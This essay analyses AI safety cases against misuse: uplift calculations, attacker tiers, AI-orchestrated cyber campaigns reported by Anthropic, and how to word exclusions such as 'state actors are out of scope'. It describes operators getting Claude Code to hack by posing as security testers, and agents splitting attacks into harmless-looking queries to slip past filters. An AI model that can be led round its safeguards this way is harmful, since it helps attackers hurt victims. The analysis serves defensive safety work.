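Stating the claim "on average" also overlooks the effect a single skilled attacker can have. The developer may have 50 testers, while thousands of people may attack the model after release. The best of them may be more skilled than any tester, and if that person publishes a method that works on almost any request, a novice can use it without any skill. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to keep testing after release, with testers who look for published methods as novices would.

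### From testers' time to expected harm

The developer combines the testers' results with estimates about attackers. In simplified form, the expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how long attackers persist, and *p(t)* is the chance that someone who persists for time *t* succeeds. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded model and again with no model. The difference is the uplift, now measured as harm across all the novices rather than as one person's chance of success.

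Suppose ten novices make an attempt each year. Eight give up after 30 days and two after 120 days. Tests show that the safeguards double the time everything takes, so someone who works for 30 days gets only as far as they would in 15 without them. The percentages below are invented.

| | Chance for each of the eight | Chance for each of the two | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 1% | 0.028 |
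| Model without safeguards | 1% | 6% | 0.200 |
| Model with safeguards | 0.3% | 2.5% | 0.074 |

Without safeguards, the model would add 0.172 successes a year, or about one every six years. With them, it adds 0.046, or about one every 22 years. The developer can multiply each figure by the damage from one success and compare the result with the limit it has set.

The calculation leaves out anyone more capable than a novice. One skilled team might also try each year without being stopped by the safeguards. If the model raised that team's chance of success from 30% to 36%, it would add 0.06 successes a year, more than it adds through the ten novices combined. The safety case relies on expert judgement for its premise that only help to novices matters.

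That premise may not hold for current models. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This is a reason to measure uplift for trained people instead of assuming it is small, although suspicious use doesn't show that the scientists intended harm or gained much from the model.

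How quickly a developer must respond also depends on the attacker. In the example, the developer allows itself a month to fix its safeguards or restrict access if the risk starts to approach the limit. Using illustrative numbers, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards and found that the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices work slowly. A month would be too long if an attacker could cause the harm within days, as someone who had already done most of the work might.

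To extend a security claim to more capable attackers, a developer needs better testers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company may need to stop attackers more sophisticated than its existing methods can simulate, including state-sponsored teams. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding weaknesses in its filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report them. In October it reported that an automated system had met this goal for its biological weapons filters.

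This is a demanding comparison because hundreds of people took part in the bounty. Anthropic still can't tell from it whether the system is as good as a state's team, because nobody knows how that team would have done in the bounty. Anthropic could reasonably claim to have tested its filters against something stronger than its volunteers, but it would need separate evidence about what states can do before claiming that the filters would stop one.

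Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They also say this kind of safety case is hard to make when someone could cause serious harm with only a few requests. Novices may need help with every stage of a project, which gives safeguards many chances to stop them, but an expert who is missing one piece of information may need only one good answer.

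## What happens to the tiers when attackers use AI

RAND separates a lone hacker from a criminal gang partly by the number of people, Sandia counts technical staff, and Common Criteria rates the skill and time an attack requires. All three treat skilled labour as scarce, and until recently it was. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, lists the difficulty of assembling enough experts among the reasons cyber attacks have rarely had the broad, lasting effects that theorists expected. If an attacker can rent similar labour from an AI company, a defender can infer much less from the attacker's headcount.

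### 832 banned accounts

Anthropic bans accounts that use its Claude models for cyber attacks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts whose activity Anthropic knew enough about to classify. They summarised what each user had done and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

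They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They added these components instead of multiplying them, so that someone who had built working malware but not yet used it would still get a substantial score. The score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

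Most users wanted help with preparation. About 69% used Claude to develop tools for attacks, usually malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Those accounts scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

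Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had one of 0.27 with the score, so each accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Anyone who relied on the scales in earlier sections would instead expect the most skilled users to be the most worrying. The median account used 16 techniques, which might have been a sign of a well-resourced group five years earlier.

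Guru and colleagues conclude that the dividing line is now orchestration, the ability to build software in which AI agents carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. Their main example is a state-sponsored group that scored 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used.

The evidence for orchestration is weaker than the evidence about skill. ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so the researchers couldn't count it across the 832 accounts as they counted techniques. One case suggests that orchestration matters, but it doesn't show how well orchestration would distinguish the other 831 accounts from one another.

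The finding about skill has limits too. The score partly reflects how much Claude helped, so an expert who needed little help could score low and still do great damage. The study also covers only Anthropic's models and only users Anthropic caught. The most skilled attackers may be better at avoiding detection, and others run open models on their own computers, where Anthropic can't see them.

### A state group and a hacktivist

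In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed the group that scored 100. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

The group's staff chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. The staff had got Claude to do this work by posing as employees of security firms testing defences. They had to check its output, because it sometimes reported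 passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same staff can handle five to ten times as much. But this group was well resourced and could build its own software for coordinating the agents, so the campaign is an example of a state saving labour, not of an amateur catching up with a state.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides better evidence of amateurs catching up. It covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that the company chose for being notable rather than typical. In one, a single French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

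The hacktivist used Claude to develop an attack on an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and gained administrator accounts on at least four sites. They took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform. They also built a search engine for looking up people linked to the political movement they opposed. Exploiting an undocumented flaw belongs in the middle class of the Defense Science Board's scale, with professional teams.

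The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. RAND's budget limits are less informative about such an attacker, because a $10,000 budget doesn't limit labour that someone else is paying for.

Another group, probably based in Changsha, China, targeted about 50 organisations and had AI agents search for software flaws around the clock. One workflow found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a month. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* credits this to "two Chinese undergraduates". Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates but didn't say how many operators there were, so the case isn't good evidence that two students can replace a team.

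Anthropic overstates the change when it concludes that the main difference between state and non-state attackers is now intent rather than sophistication. Its cases are computer intrusions, but six of the nine methods that RAND's experts thought only states could manage involve physical access or pressure on people and institutions. Even in hacking, using AI doesn't guarantee success against a hard target. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

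It is easier to accept Anthropic's more modest conclusion that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. Sandia's researchers ranked the attacker of Estonia by the scale and coordination of the attacks. Someone making a similar inference today might mistake one person with a set of AI agents for a large organisation.

### Faster and cheaper, but not new

The UK government's cybersecurity agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has described the change more cautiously. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. This made them faster, more persistent and more thorough, at lower cost.

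But the NCSC also said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the agency warned that this might change.

Anthropic largely agrees, and describes the attacks in its own report as familiar. The two accounts differ mainly over undocumented flaws, probably because the NCSC described incidents that organisations had reported, while Anthropic selected its most notable investigations. Together they suggest that AI mostly makes low-tier attacks easier, while helping a few small operators do things that once took a professional team.

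Cheaper attacks can undermine a security claim even if they involve nothing new, because attackers can afford more attempts. RAND's scores are for a single operation, so if a company faced ten times as many attempts, the scores would stay the same even though the company would be much less safe.

The NCSC's November statement may also soon be out of date, because it describes attacks that had already happened. In December the agency published a post with a more alarming title, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

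### Cathedral's 12 hours inside Anthropic

Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic's business systems is hard to place on any of the scales. Cathedral, a start-up founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, ran its AI agents under Anthropic's bug bounty programme. In a draft report, it said the agents took less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*).

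Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contact details and basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

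Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible. Both companies had a commercial interest in their version of events, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic's customers trust it with their data.

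The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, to review Cathedral's report. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said many companies face the same risk when they connect outside software to their systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

The intrusion took twelve hours, well within the several days RAND allows an OC1 amateur. But Cathedral has raised $160 million, and a skilled team may have spent months building its agents. RAND counts such tools as infrastructure, so the intrusion could match an amateur's in time but a professional team's in infrastructure. If Cathedral had published its agents, an amateur might have repeated the intrusion until somebody fixed the flaws.

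### An OC2 operator with $10,000 of AI labour

RAND's OC2 operator is one professional with up to $10,000 and several weeks, or about 20 working days. Suppose the operator spends the whole budget on AI agents, and $10 buys as much work as an experienced professional does in a day. This price is illustrative, since real prices vary with the model and the task. The operator then gets 1,000 days of work, more than the roughly 840 that an OC3 team puts in. At $100 a day, the operator gets only 100 days, far less than the team. To match the team's total, the price must be below about $12 a day.

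Labour is only part of RAND's definitions, however.

| What attackers at higher levels have | Does the operator with AI have it? |
|---|---|
| About 840 person-days of labour (OC3) | Yes, at $10 a day |
| The skills of ten security professionals (OC3) | Partly: agents can find flaws, write attacks and sort stolen data, but the operator has to recognise false results |
| Several months to work (OC3) | No |
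| Major infrastructure for cyberattacks (OC3) | Partly: free attack software replaces some of it |
| An insider's access (OC3) | No, unless the operator steals a login or recruits an employee |
| About 25,000 person-days of labour (OC4) | No: it would cost about $250,000 |
| People who recruit spies and break into buildings (OC4) | No |
| Vast infrastructure, legal cover and intercepted communications (OC4) | No |

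*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes a similar judgement about state-level attacks. Its estimates assume that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, would not greatly help operations that need rare access, long-term stealth and strategic intent. This is an assumption rather than a test result, but it fits the last two rows of the table.

The operator's time is another limit. If checking each day of AI work takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 days of it takes 167 hours, slightly more than the operator's 20 eight-hour days. If each check takes half an hour, the operator can check only 320 days of work, well short of an OC3 team's output. An AI that makes fewer mistakes could therefore help this attacker more than a cheaper AI would.

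AI labour may matter more for an insider. A disgruntled researcher who spends $10,000 on AI agents might have both an employee's access and a criminal team's hacking skill. A company that prepared separately for the criminal teams and the insiders in OC3 may not be ready for someone who combines their strengths.

More capable attackers can also buy AI labour. The table shows the result if every attacker spends the full budget RAND assigns it on AI labour at $10 a day.

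| Level | Person-days without AI | Person-days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 4 | 104 |
| OC2 | 20 | 1,020 |
| OC3 (teams) | 840 | 100,840 |
| OC4 | 25,000 | 1,025,000 |
| OC5 | 750,000 | 100,750,000 |

At this price, attackers at every level below OC5 have more labour than those one level above had without AI. The order of the levels stays the same, but OC3 goes from having about 42 times as much labour as OC2 to 99 times as much, because money now buys labour directly and the OC3 team has 100 times as much money. The largest totals are unrealistic, since nobody could check 100 million days of work or find a use for it all. But a company whose defences haven't changed since 2024 would face stronger attackers at each level.

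If the company promised to withstand OC2, a customer also couldn't tell whether the promise still covered one person with four weeks and $10,000. That person fits OC2 by the resources RAND lists. But RAND treats each definition as an upper limit, so an operation clearly more capable than the one it had in mind for OC2 belongs in OC3.

### Re-dating the tiers or defining them by effects

RAND could deal with this by updating the levels regularly. Common Criteria partly does so already, because evaluators score an attack by the effort it takes at the time of the test. Suppose AI lets a proficient person carry out the attack on the encrypted USB drive in one week, where it used to take an expert three. Even if nobody changes the manual, the score falls from 22 to 16, and the drive can no longer qualify for AVA_VAN.4.

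RAND's levels describe attackers' resources, so someone would have to rewrite them to account for AI. RAND kept its 2024 definitions in its July 2026 study of algorithmic insights. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories for orchestration to ATT&CK, which is used to classify attacks, and Anthropic is discussing possible changes with MITRE. With such categories, analysts could count how often orchestration appears across many cases.

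To revise its levels, RAND would need to measure how much AI helps attackers of different skill levels. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomised trial RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how AI access affects lower-skilled attackers by having 157 people attempt cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. But any such measurement becomes outdated as models improve. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen every class of attacker it investigated adopt the way of working that it had documented in a single state campaign in November 2025.

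Updating the tiers would also change what old claims mean. If RAND added AI labour to OC2, a company that promised in 2024 to withstand OC2 might appear to have promised more than it had tested for. Companies would need to say which edition of the tiers they meant.

The alternative is to define tiers by the effects attackers achieve, so that it doesn't matter whether people or software do the work. A tier might include anyone who can break into 14 organisations in a month. But effects also depend on the victims, which is the same problem Sandia's levels have with damage. The French-speaking hacktivist's 14 successes may have been due as much to the targets' weak security as to the attacker's ability.

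A better version would define tiers by performance on a standard task, such as finding an unknown flaw in a fully updated web browser within a month. An evaluator could give the same task to a person, a team or a person with AI agents. This should work well for hacking, but it is hard to imagine a standard task for legal cover or for getting a spy hired, which matter more at OC4 and OC5.

For the lower levels, it may be simpler to list AI among the attacker's resources. Zhang already grades skill with AI separately, and the third tier, for people who build tools and workflows around models, is close to what Guru and colleagues mean by orchestration. A company could promise to withstand one professional with four weeks, $10,000 and any AI model on sale on the date of the test. It could then hire such a person, and repeat the test when a better model came out, without waiting for RAND to revise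 its tiers. The promise wouldn't cover someone with a month's supply of stolen API keys, so it would have to specify a limit on the amount of AI work as well as on the money spent on it.

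## One exclusion written two ways: by identity and by capability

Suppose a developer writes a safety case for an AI assistant that is good at hacking. The developer claims that the safeguards will keep users from getting substantial help breaking into other people's computers, then adds that "state actors are out of scope." The developer could instead define the exclusion by setting limits on what an attacker has. The limits below are invented and apply to a single operation.

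| Attribute | Limit |
|---|---|
| People | Five |
| Time | Three months |
| Money | $250,000, including pay and tools but not AI |
| Expertise | Experienced security testers, with any attack tool that is public |
| Access | Ordinary customer accounts, with no exemption from filters, no employee login and no copy of the weights |
| AI assistance | $50,000 of other companies' models, at list prices on the date of the test |

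In this version, an operation is out of scope if it exceeds any limit. Stolen resources count at market price, so an attacker using stolen API keys reaches the AI limit as fast as one who pays for access.

Five people working for three months put in about 315 days of work. At the illustrative price used earlier, $10 for a day's worth of AI labour, the AI limit adds another 5,000 days. Without the last row, the description would leave out most of the attacker's labour.

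The developer should set the limits before testing. Zhang compares this with the plans that medical researchers and economists commit to before a trial. A developer that chose its limits afterwards could put them just below the first attack that worked.

### How much of a state makes a "state actor"

The identity version has only one term to define, but defining it is harder than it looks because governments can be involved in an attack to very different degrees. Healey (2012) proposed a ten-step spectrum of state responsibility in *Beyond Attribution*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank.

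| Step | What the government does |
|---|---|
| 1. State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack |
| 2. State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates but can't stop it |
| 3. State-ignored | Knows about it and takes no action |
| 4. State-encouraged | Encourages the outsiders who run it |
| 5. State-shaped | Gives those outsiders some support |
| 6. State-coordinated | Coordinates them, for example by suggesting details |
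| 7. State-ordered | Directs them to attack on its behalf |
| 8. State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of some of its own cyber forces, which attack |
| 9. State-executed | Attacks with forces under its direct control |
| 10. State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and outsiders together |

Nearly everyone would call the attackers at step 9 state actors, and hardly anyone would at step 1. Lloyd's fourth model clause applies when a state carries out, directs or controls an attack, roughly step 7 and above. It may not cover step 8, where the government has lost control of the attackers. Someone worried about gangs that a government tolerates might count attackers as state actors from step 3 up.

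Some attackers are hard to classify even when investigators know a lot about them. In 2018, US prosecutors charged a programmer with belonging to a North Korean hacking team, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. They alleged that the programmer worked for a government front company with offices in China and North Korea. The company's programmers also did ordinary work for paying clients around the world. An AI developer reviewing the company's account might see only a software business.

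Healey wanted to help governments decide whom to blame, so the steps measure a government's responsibility for an attack rather than the attacker's capability. A gang whose government ignores it may be far more skilled than a few rogue officers. The developer could make its exclusion more precise by naming a step, but its customers still wouldn't know what the excluded attackers can do.

### Four attackers

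The two versions give different answers for four attackers who might use the assistant.

| Attacker | "State actors are out of scope" | Could anyone know beforehand? | Capability limits | Could anyone know beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State unit sending ordinary phishing emails | Out of scope | Only by seeing through the unit's cover | In scope | Yes |
| Criminal group using a leaked state tool | In scope, unless a state is behind the group | Often not | In scope once the tool is public | Yes, after the leak |
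| Employee recruited by a foreign service | Unclear | No | Out of scope | Yes |
| Lone user with many AI agents | In scope | Yes, if the user really is alone | In scope up to $50,000 of AI | Yes, for AI on sale at the time of the test |

Three military intelligence officers open ordinary accounts and spend two weeks getting the assistant to write emails that will trick officials at a foreign ministry. The identity version excludes them because of their employer. Under the capability version, their operation is small enough that the developer has promised to stop it. The developer can test that promise without recognising the officers when they sign up, by giving testers the same accounts and seeing whether they get the emails written.

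The same people may run both simple and advanced operations. In *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, the U.S. Department of Justice accused one Russian military intelligence officer of helping to write the NotPetya malware and of preparing phishing emails aimed at the 2018 Winter Olympics. If the accusations are true, an exclusion written by identity excuses the developer from stopping the emails as well as the malware.

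That is generous to the developer, because good defences can stop a state's simpler attacks. For example, the North Korean team allegedly sent malicious emails to the defence company Lockheed Martin, often posing as recruiters from its competitors, but it failed to get in.

**The gang with a leaked tool.** EternalBlue, a program that attacks a flaw in Windows, spread from a state to many other users within weeks. The NSA developed it and kept the flaw secret for more than five years. When the agency learned that someone might have stolen the program, it warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

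The WannaCry attack of 12 May 2017 used EternalBlue to spread ransomware, and US prosecutors later linked the attack to the North Korean team. By 18 May, Canada's cyber incident response centre had issued an alert, *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Miner Distribution Campaign* (CCIRC, 2017), about attackers who used EternalBlue to make other people's computers mine cryptocurrency. NotPetya used it in June. The attackers' aims ranged from petty profit to sabotage, and none of them had to discover the flaw that EternalBlue exploits.

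Suppose four criminals download EternalBlue and ask the assistant to adapt it to another version of Windows. The identity version covers them because no state is helping them, although their main tool took a state to build. But a victim might not be able to tell them from a state. WannaCry demanded ransoms, as criminals do. Prosecutors filed a complaint over WannaCry almost 13 months after the attack, and the NotPetya charges took more than three years. Governments publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya sooner, but still months after the attacks.

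Even a tool's origin may lack official confirmation. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) traced WannaCry's exploits to a theft from the NSA. Fortune (2017) reported that White House officials defended the government's handling of software flaws without confirming the link. If the developer tried to fix the identity version by also excluding "state tools", it might not be able to tell whether an attack was excluded until a government admitted to making the tool used.

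By the capability limits, EternalBlue was out of scope on 13 April 2017 and in scope two days later. The change makes sense because by then anyone could get the tool, including the developer's testers. The capability version is harder to apply to secret tools. According to Symantec's *Buckeye*, a spying group called Buckeye was using a variant of another tool from the same collection in March 2016, about a year before the Shadow Brokers published it. Symantec couldn't establish how Buckeye got the tool, though the group may have rebuilt it from captured network traffic. In 2016, a developer couldn't have known that Buckeye exceeded the limit on tools.

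A similar thing happened in 2025 with a kit of 23 exploits for iPhones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) tracked it from a customer of a surveillance company to suspected Russian spies, and then to a profit-seeking group in China. The Hacker News (2026) reported that iVerify, a mobile security company, saw similarities to earlier tools from groups affiliated with the US government. Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands but suspects an active second-hand market. It has since found several surveillance companies and suspected state groups sharing another set of iPhone exploits, DarkSword. If such trading is common, knowing who built a tool doesn't help much in predicting who will use it next year.

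An engineer at the developer can use a version of the assistant without filters, and a foreign intelligence service pays the engineer to ask it questions. The engineer seems to belong at Healey's step 7, since a state is directing an outsider. But if the service merely encourages an engineer who already sympathises with its cause, step 4 fits better. The engineer may believe the money comes from a consulting firm. Because the recruitment is secret, colleagues can't tell beforehand whether the exclusion written by identity covers this person.

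The capability version excludes the engineer because of their access, no matter who is paying them. The developer can list everyone with that access before it releases the model. If 60 people have it, customers learn that the claim excludes all 60, including an engineer with a grudge and no foreign contacts. Knowing this doesn't make customers safer, but it lets them ask why so many people need an unfiltered version.

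Suppose one person runs 200 AI agents, built on other companies' models, for six weeks. The agents split a hacking project into thousands of harmless-looking questions, ask the assistant each one and assemble the answers. This person isn't a state actor, so under the identity version the developer has promised to stop them, even if the agents do as much work as a government team. Under the capability version, the promise covers this person if they spend $40,000 on AI, but not if they spend $60,000.

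A tester with $50,000 to spend on AI can try the same thing, but the result will go out of date as models improve or get cheaper. List prices also don't measure what someone can do with a model run on their own computers. Epoch AI, a research institute that Zhang cites, estimated that such models trail the leading closed ones by six months to a year. The developer would therefore need to limit computing time as well as spending.

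### What testing can settle

The main advantage of capability limits is that the developer knows what to test. It can hire five experienced people for three months, give them the stated budget and see whether they succeed.

The identity version can be partly tested. A private team isn't a state actor, so it disproves the claim if it gets past the safeguards. That is true even of a team of 500 specialists with $100 million, so the developer may have promised far more than it meant to. But if a team fails, the developer can't tell whether it has tested enough, because nobody has said how capable a non-state attacker might be.

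If a capability limit covers teams of up to five people, adding a sixth puts an operation out of scope but barely changes the danger. After a real attack, the developer may not know whether it faced five people or six. It can still hire a team within the limits to test whether they could have done the same thing. The test may take weeks and its result may be disputed, but the developer doesn't have to identify the attackers first.

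Healey thought many analysts overestimated the problem of identifying attackers because of "attribution fixation", the assumption that they had to trace the attacking machines before they could say which nation was behind an attack. Healey argued that governments could instead hold nations responsible for major attacks from their territory or by their citizens. This approach suits a government considering sanctions, which can act without knowing exactly who typed the commands, but it doesn't help an AI developer decide before release what its safeguards have to withstand. It could also make the identity version of the exclusion much broader, because a nation might be responsible for attackers it neither paid nor directed.

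Analysts sometimes infer an attacker's identity from its capability. *Threat Actor Type Inference and Characterization within Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2021) notes that analysts often profile attackers without knowing who they are, and proposes rules for assigning types such as "nation-state" from a set of attributes. This may be useful for studying attackers, but it can make an exclusion circular. If investigators conclude that an attack came from a state because it was sophisticated, "state actors are out of scope" becomes "sophisticated attackers are out of scope", with no definition of sophisticated. The developer would then have an incentive to call every successful attack sophisticated.

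### What a budget leaves out

The best argument for the identity version is that states differ from other attackers in ways that headcounts and budgets don't reflect, such as motive. *Cyber Threat Intelligence Model* (2021) argues that an attacker's motivation narrows the likely targets and affects how intense and persistent an attack will be. In 2014 the North Korean team allegedly attacked Sony Pictures in retaliation for a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader. It also sent malicious emails to a British company that was making a series about a nuclear scientist taken prisoner in North Korea. A film studio that looked only at attackers' budgets would have had little reason to expect such an attack.

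Motive mostly affects whether someone will attack, though, while the developer's claim is about whether the safeguards will hold. The developer can include motive when estimating how many attempts to expect. Calling an attacker a "state" doesn't establish its motive either. The same team allegedly stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and tried to steal at least $1 billion from banks in total, as one would expect of criminals.

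Persistence is harder to handle. An intelligence service might fail for three months, then start again with five new people and a new budget. Each operation would be within the limits, but the developer has tested only one. This is a gap in the rewritten exclusion, and the developer could close it by also limiting the number of operations a year. It would then have to test whether later teams could build on what earlier ones had learned.

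A government may also have the legal power to order a company in its territory to hand over a customer's data or give government officers access to a system, which no ordinary attacker can buy. But most governments have no such power over any particular company, so "state actor" is too broad a term for those that do. The developer could instead exclude anyone who can legally compel it or its suppliers to give access.

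Immunity matters because some safeguards work by threatening users with consequences. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer verifies users' identities, bans accounts that make suspicious requests and reports the worst cases to the authorities. An officer of the local government has little to fear from a police report. The government can also issue genuine identity documents in invented names, so the officer can return after every ban, whereas a private group might have to buy forged documents and risk prison each time.

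A gang at Healey's step 3 may also be safe from arrest at home. If the exclusion names only state employees, the security claim still covers that gang, as if the threat of prosecution deterred it. An exclusion for any attacker with this immunity would apply to both the gang and the officer.

Finally, "state actors are out of scope" is short enough that a manager who would skip a table of six limits will probably notice it, but readers may understand it differently. *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025), a paper on studying attackers by luring them into decoy systems, describes nation-states as the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. Someone who shares that picture may think the developer has excluded only elite hackers, when it has also excluded three officers with a phishing email. Merck and its insurers spent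 years in court over a phrase that presumably also looked clear when they agreed to it.

### A mixed wording

The developer could combine the two versions:

> An operation is out of scope if it exceeds any limit in the table, as a major operation by a well-funded intelligence service would. It is also out of scope if the attacker can legally compel us or our suppliers to give access, can obtain genuine identity documents in false names, or is protected from prosecution. All other operations are in scope, even if a state runs them.

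The intelligence service is only an example, so it helps readers picture the excluded attackers but doesn't define them. RAND uses the titles of its levels in the same way, and its definitions take precedence. Clymer and colleagues come close to this form when they define a novice by experience and money, but they then introduce "lone wolf" with "equivalently". "For example" would have been safer, because a professor of computer science acting alone is a lone wolf but not a novice.

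The mixed wording changes the result for the phishing unit. Its officers are probably immune from prosecution at home, so the second sentence excludes them even though their operation is small. The developer could narrow the exclusion to attackers who use a special power to get past the safeguards. If the officers never get banned and never need false papers, their immunity makes no difference and the operation stays in scope. The developer would then have to judge in each case whether a power mattered, but that is a better test than whether the attackers work for a government.

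The list of powers will also be incomplete. A foreign service might threaten an engineer's parents, who live in its country, until the engineer gives it access. This differs from legally compelling the company, and the developer may not have thought to list it. The access limit happens to exclude this engineer, but there may be no similar limit to exclude attackers who use other unlisted powers. Adding "and similar powers" would cover the omissions, but it would let the developer decide after an attack what counts as similar.

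A more serious problem is attackers who are strong on one attribute and weak on the rest. An amateur who works alone for four months with $500 and no AI is out of scope because they exceed the time limit by a month, even though they are weaker than the five testers in almost every other way. The developer could exclude only operations that exceed all six limits, but then it would have promised to stop a billionaire with one employee, or an engineer with an unfiltered model.

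If each of the six attributes is either within its limit or above it, there are 64 combinations. One is within every limit and one is above them all. The other 62 exceed some limits but not others, so they are all out of scope if the developer writes "any" and all in scope if the developer writes "all". Neither choice is likely to be right for all 62. A points system like Common Criteria's would allow finer distinctions, but it would let extra time make up for missing skill.

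A better solution is to describe several attacker profiles and test against each. The developer might choose the team of five, a lone amateur with a year, and a single user with $500,000 worth of AI. Its claim would cover any operation that stays within all the limits of at least one profile. The four-month amateur would then be in scope, and the engineer with an unfiltered model would stay out. But each extra profile requires another test, and the developer can't finish a year-long test of a model it wants to release next month. It would have to rely partly on estimates for the amateur with a year or leave that profile out of scope.

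The mixed wording should also state whether each group is out of scope because the safeguards might not stop it or because the assistant might add little to what it can already do. The wording also doesn't settle what happens when an excluded attacker passes something on to one who is in scope. Suppose an intelligence service with 100 people finds a way past the safeguards, and someone leaks the method to a teenager, much as the Shadow Brokers leaked EternalBlue. The teenager's operation is within every limit, so the developer has promised to stop it. But the developer never tested its safeguards against that method, because the people who found it were out of scope.
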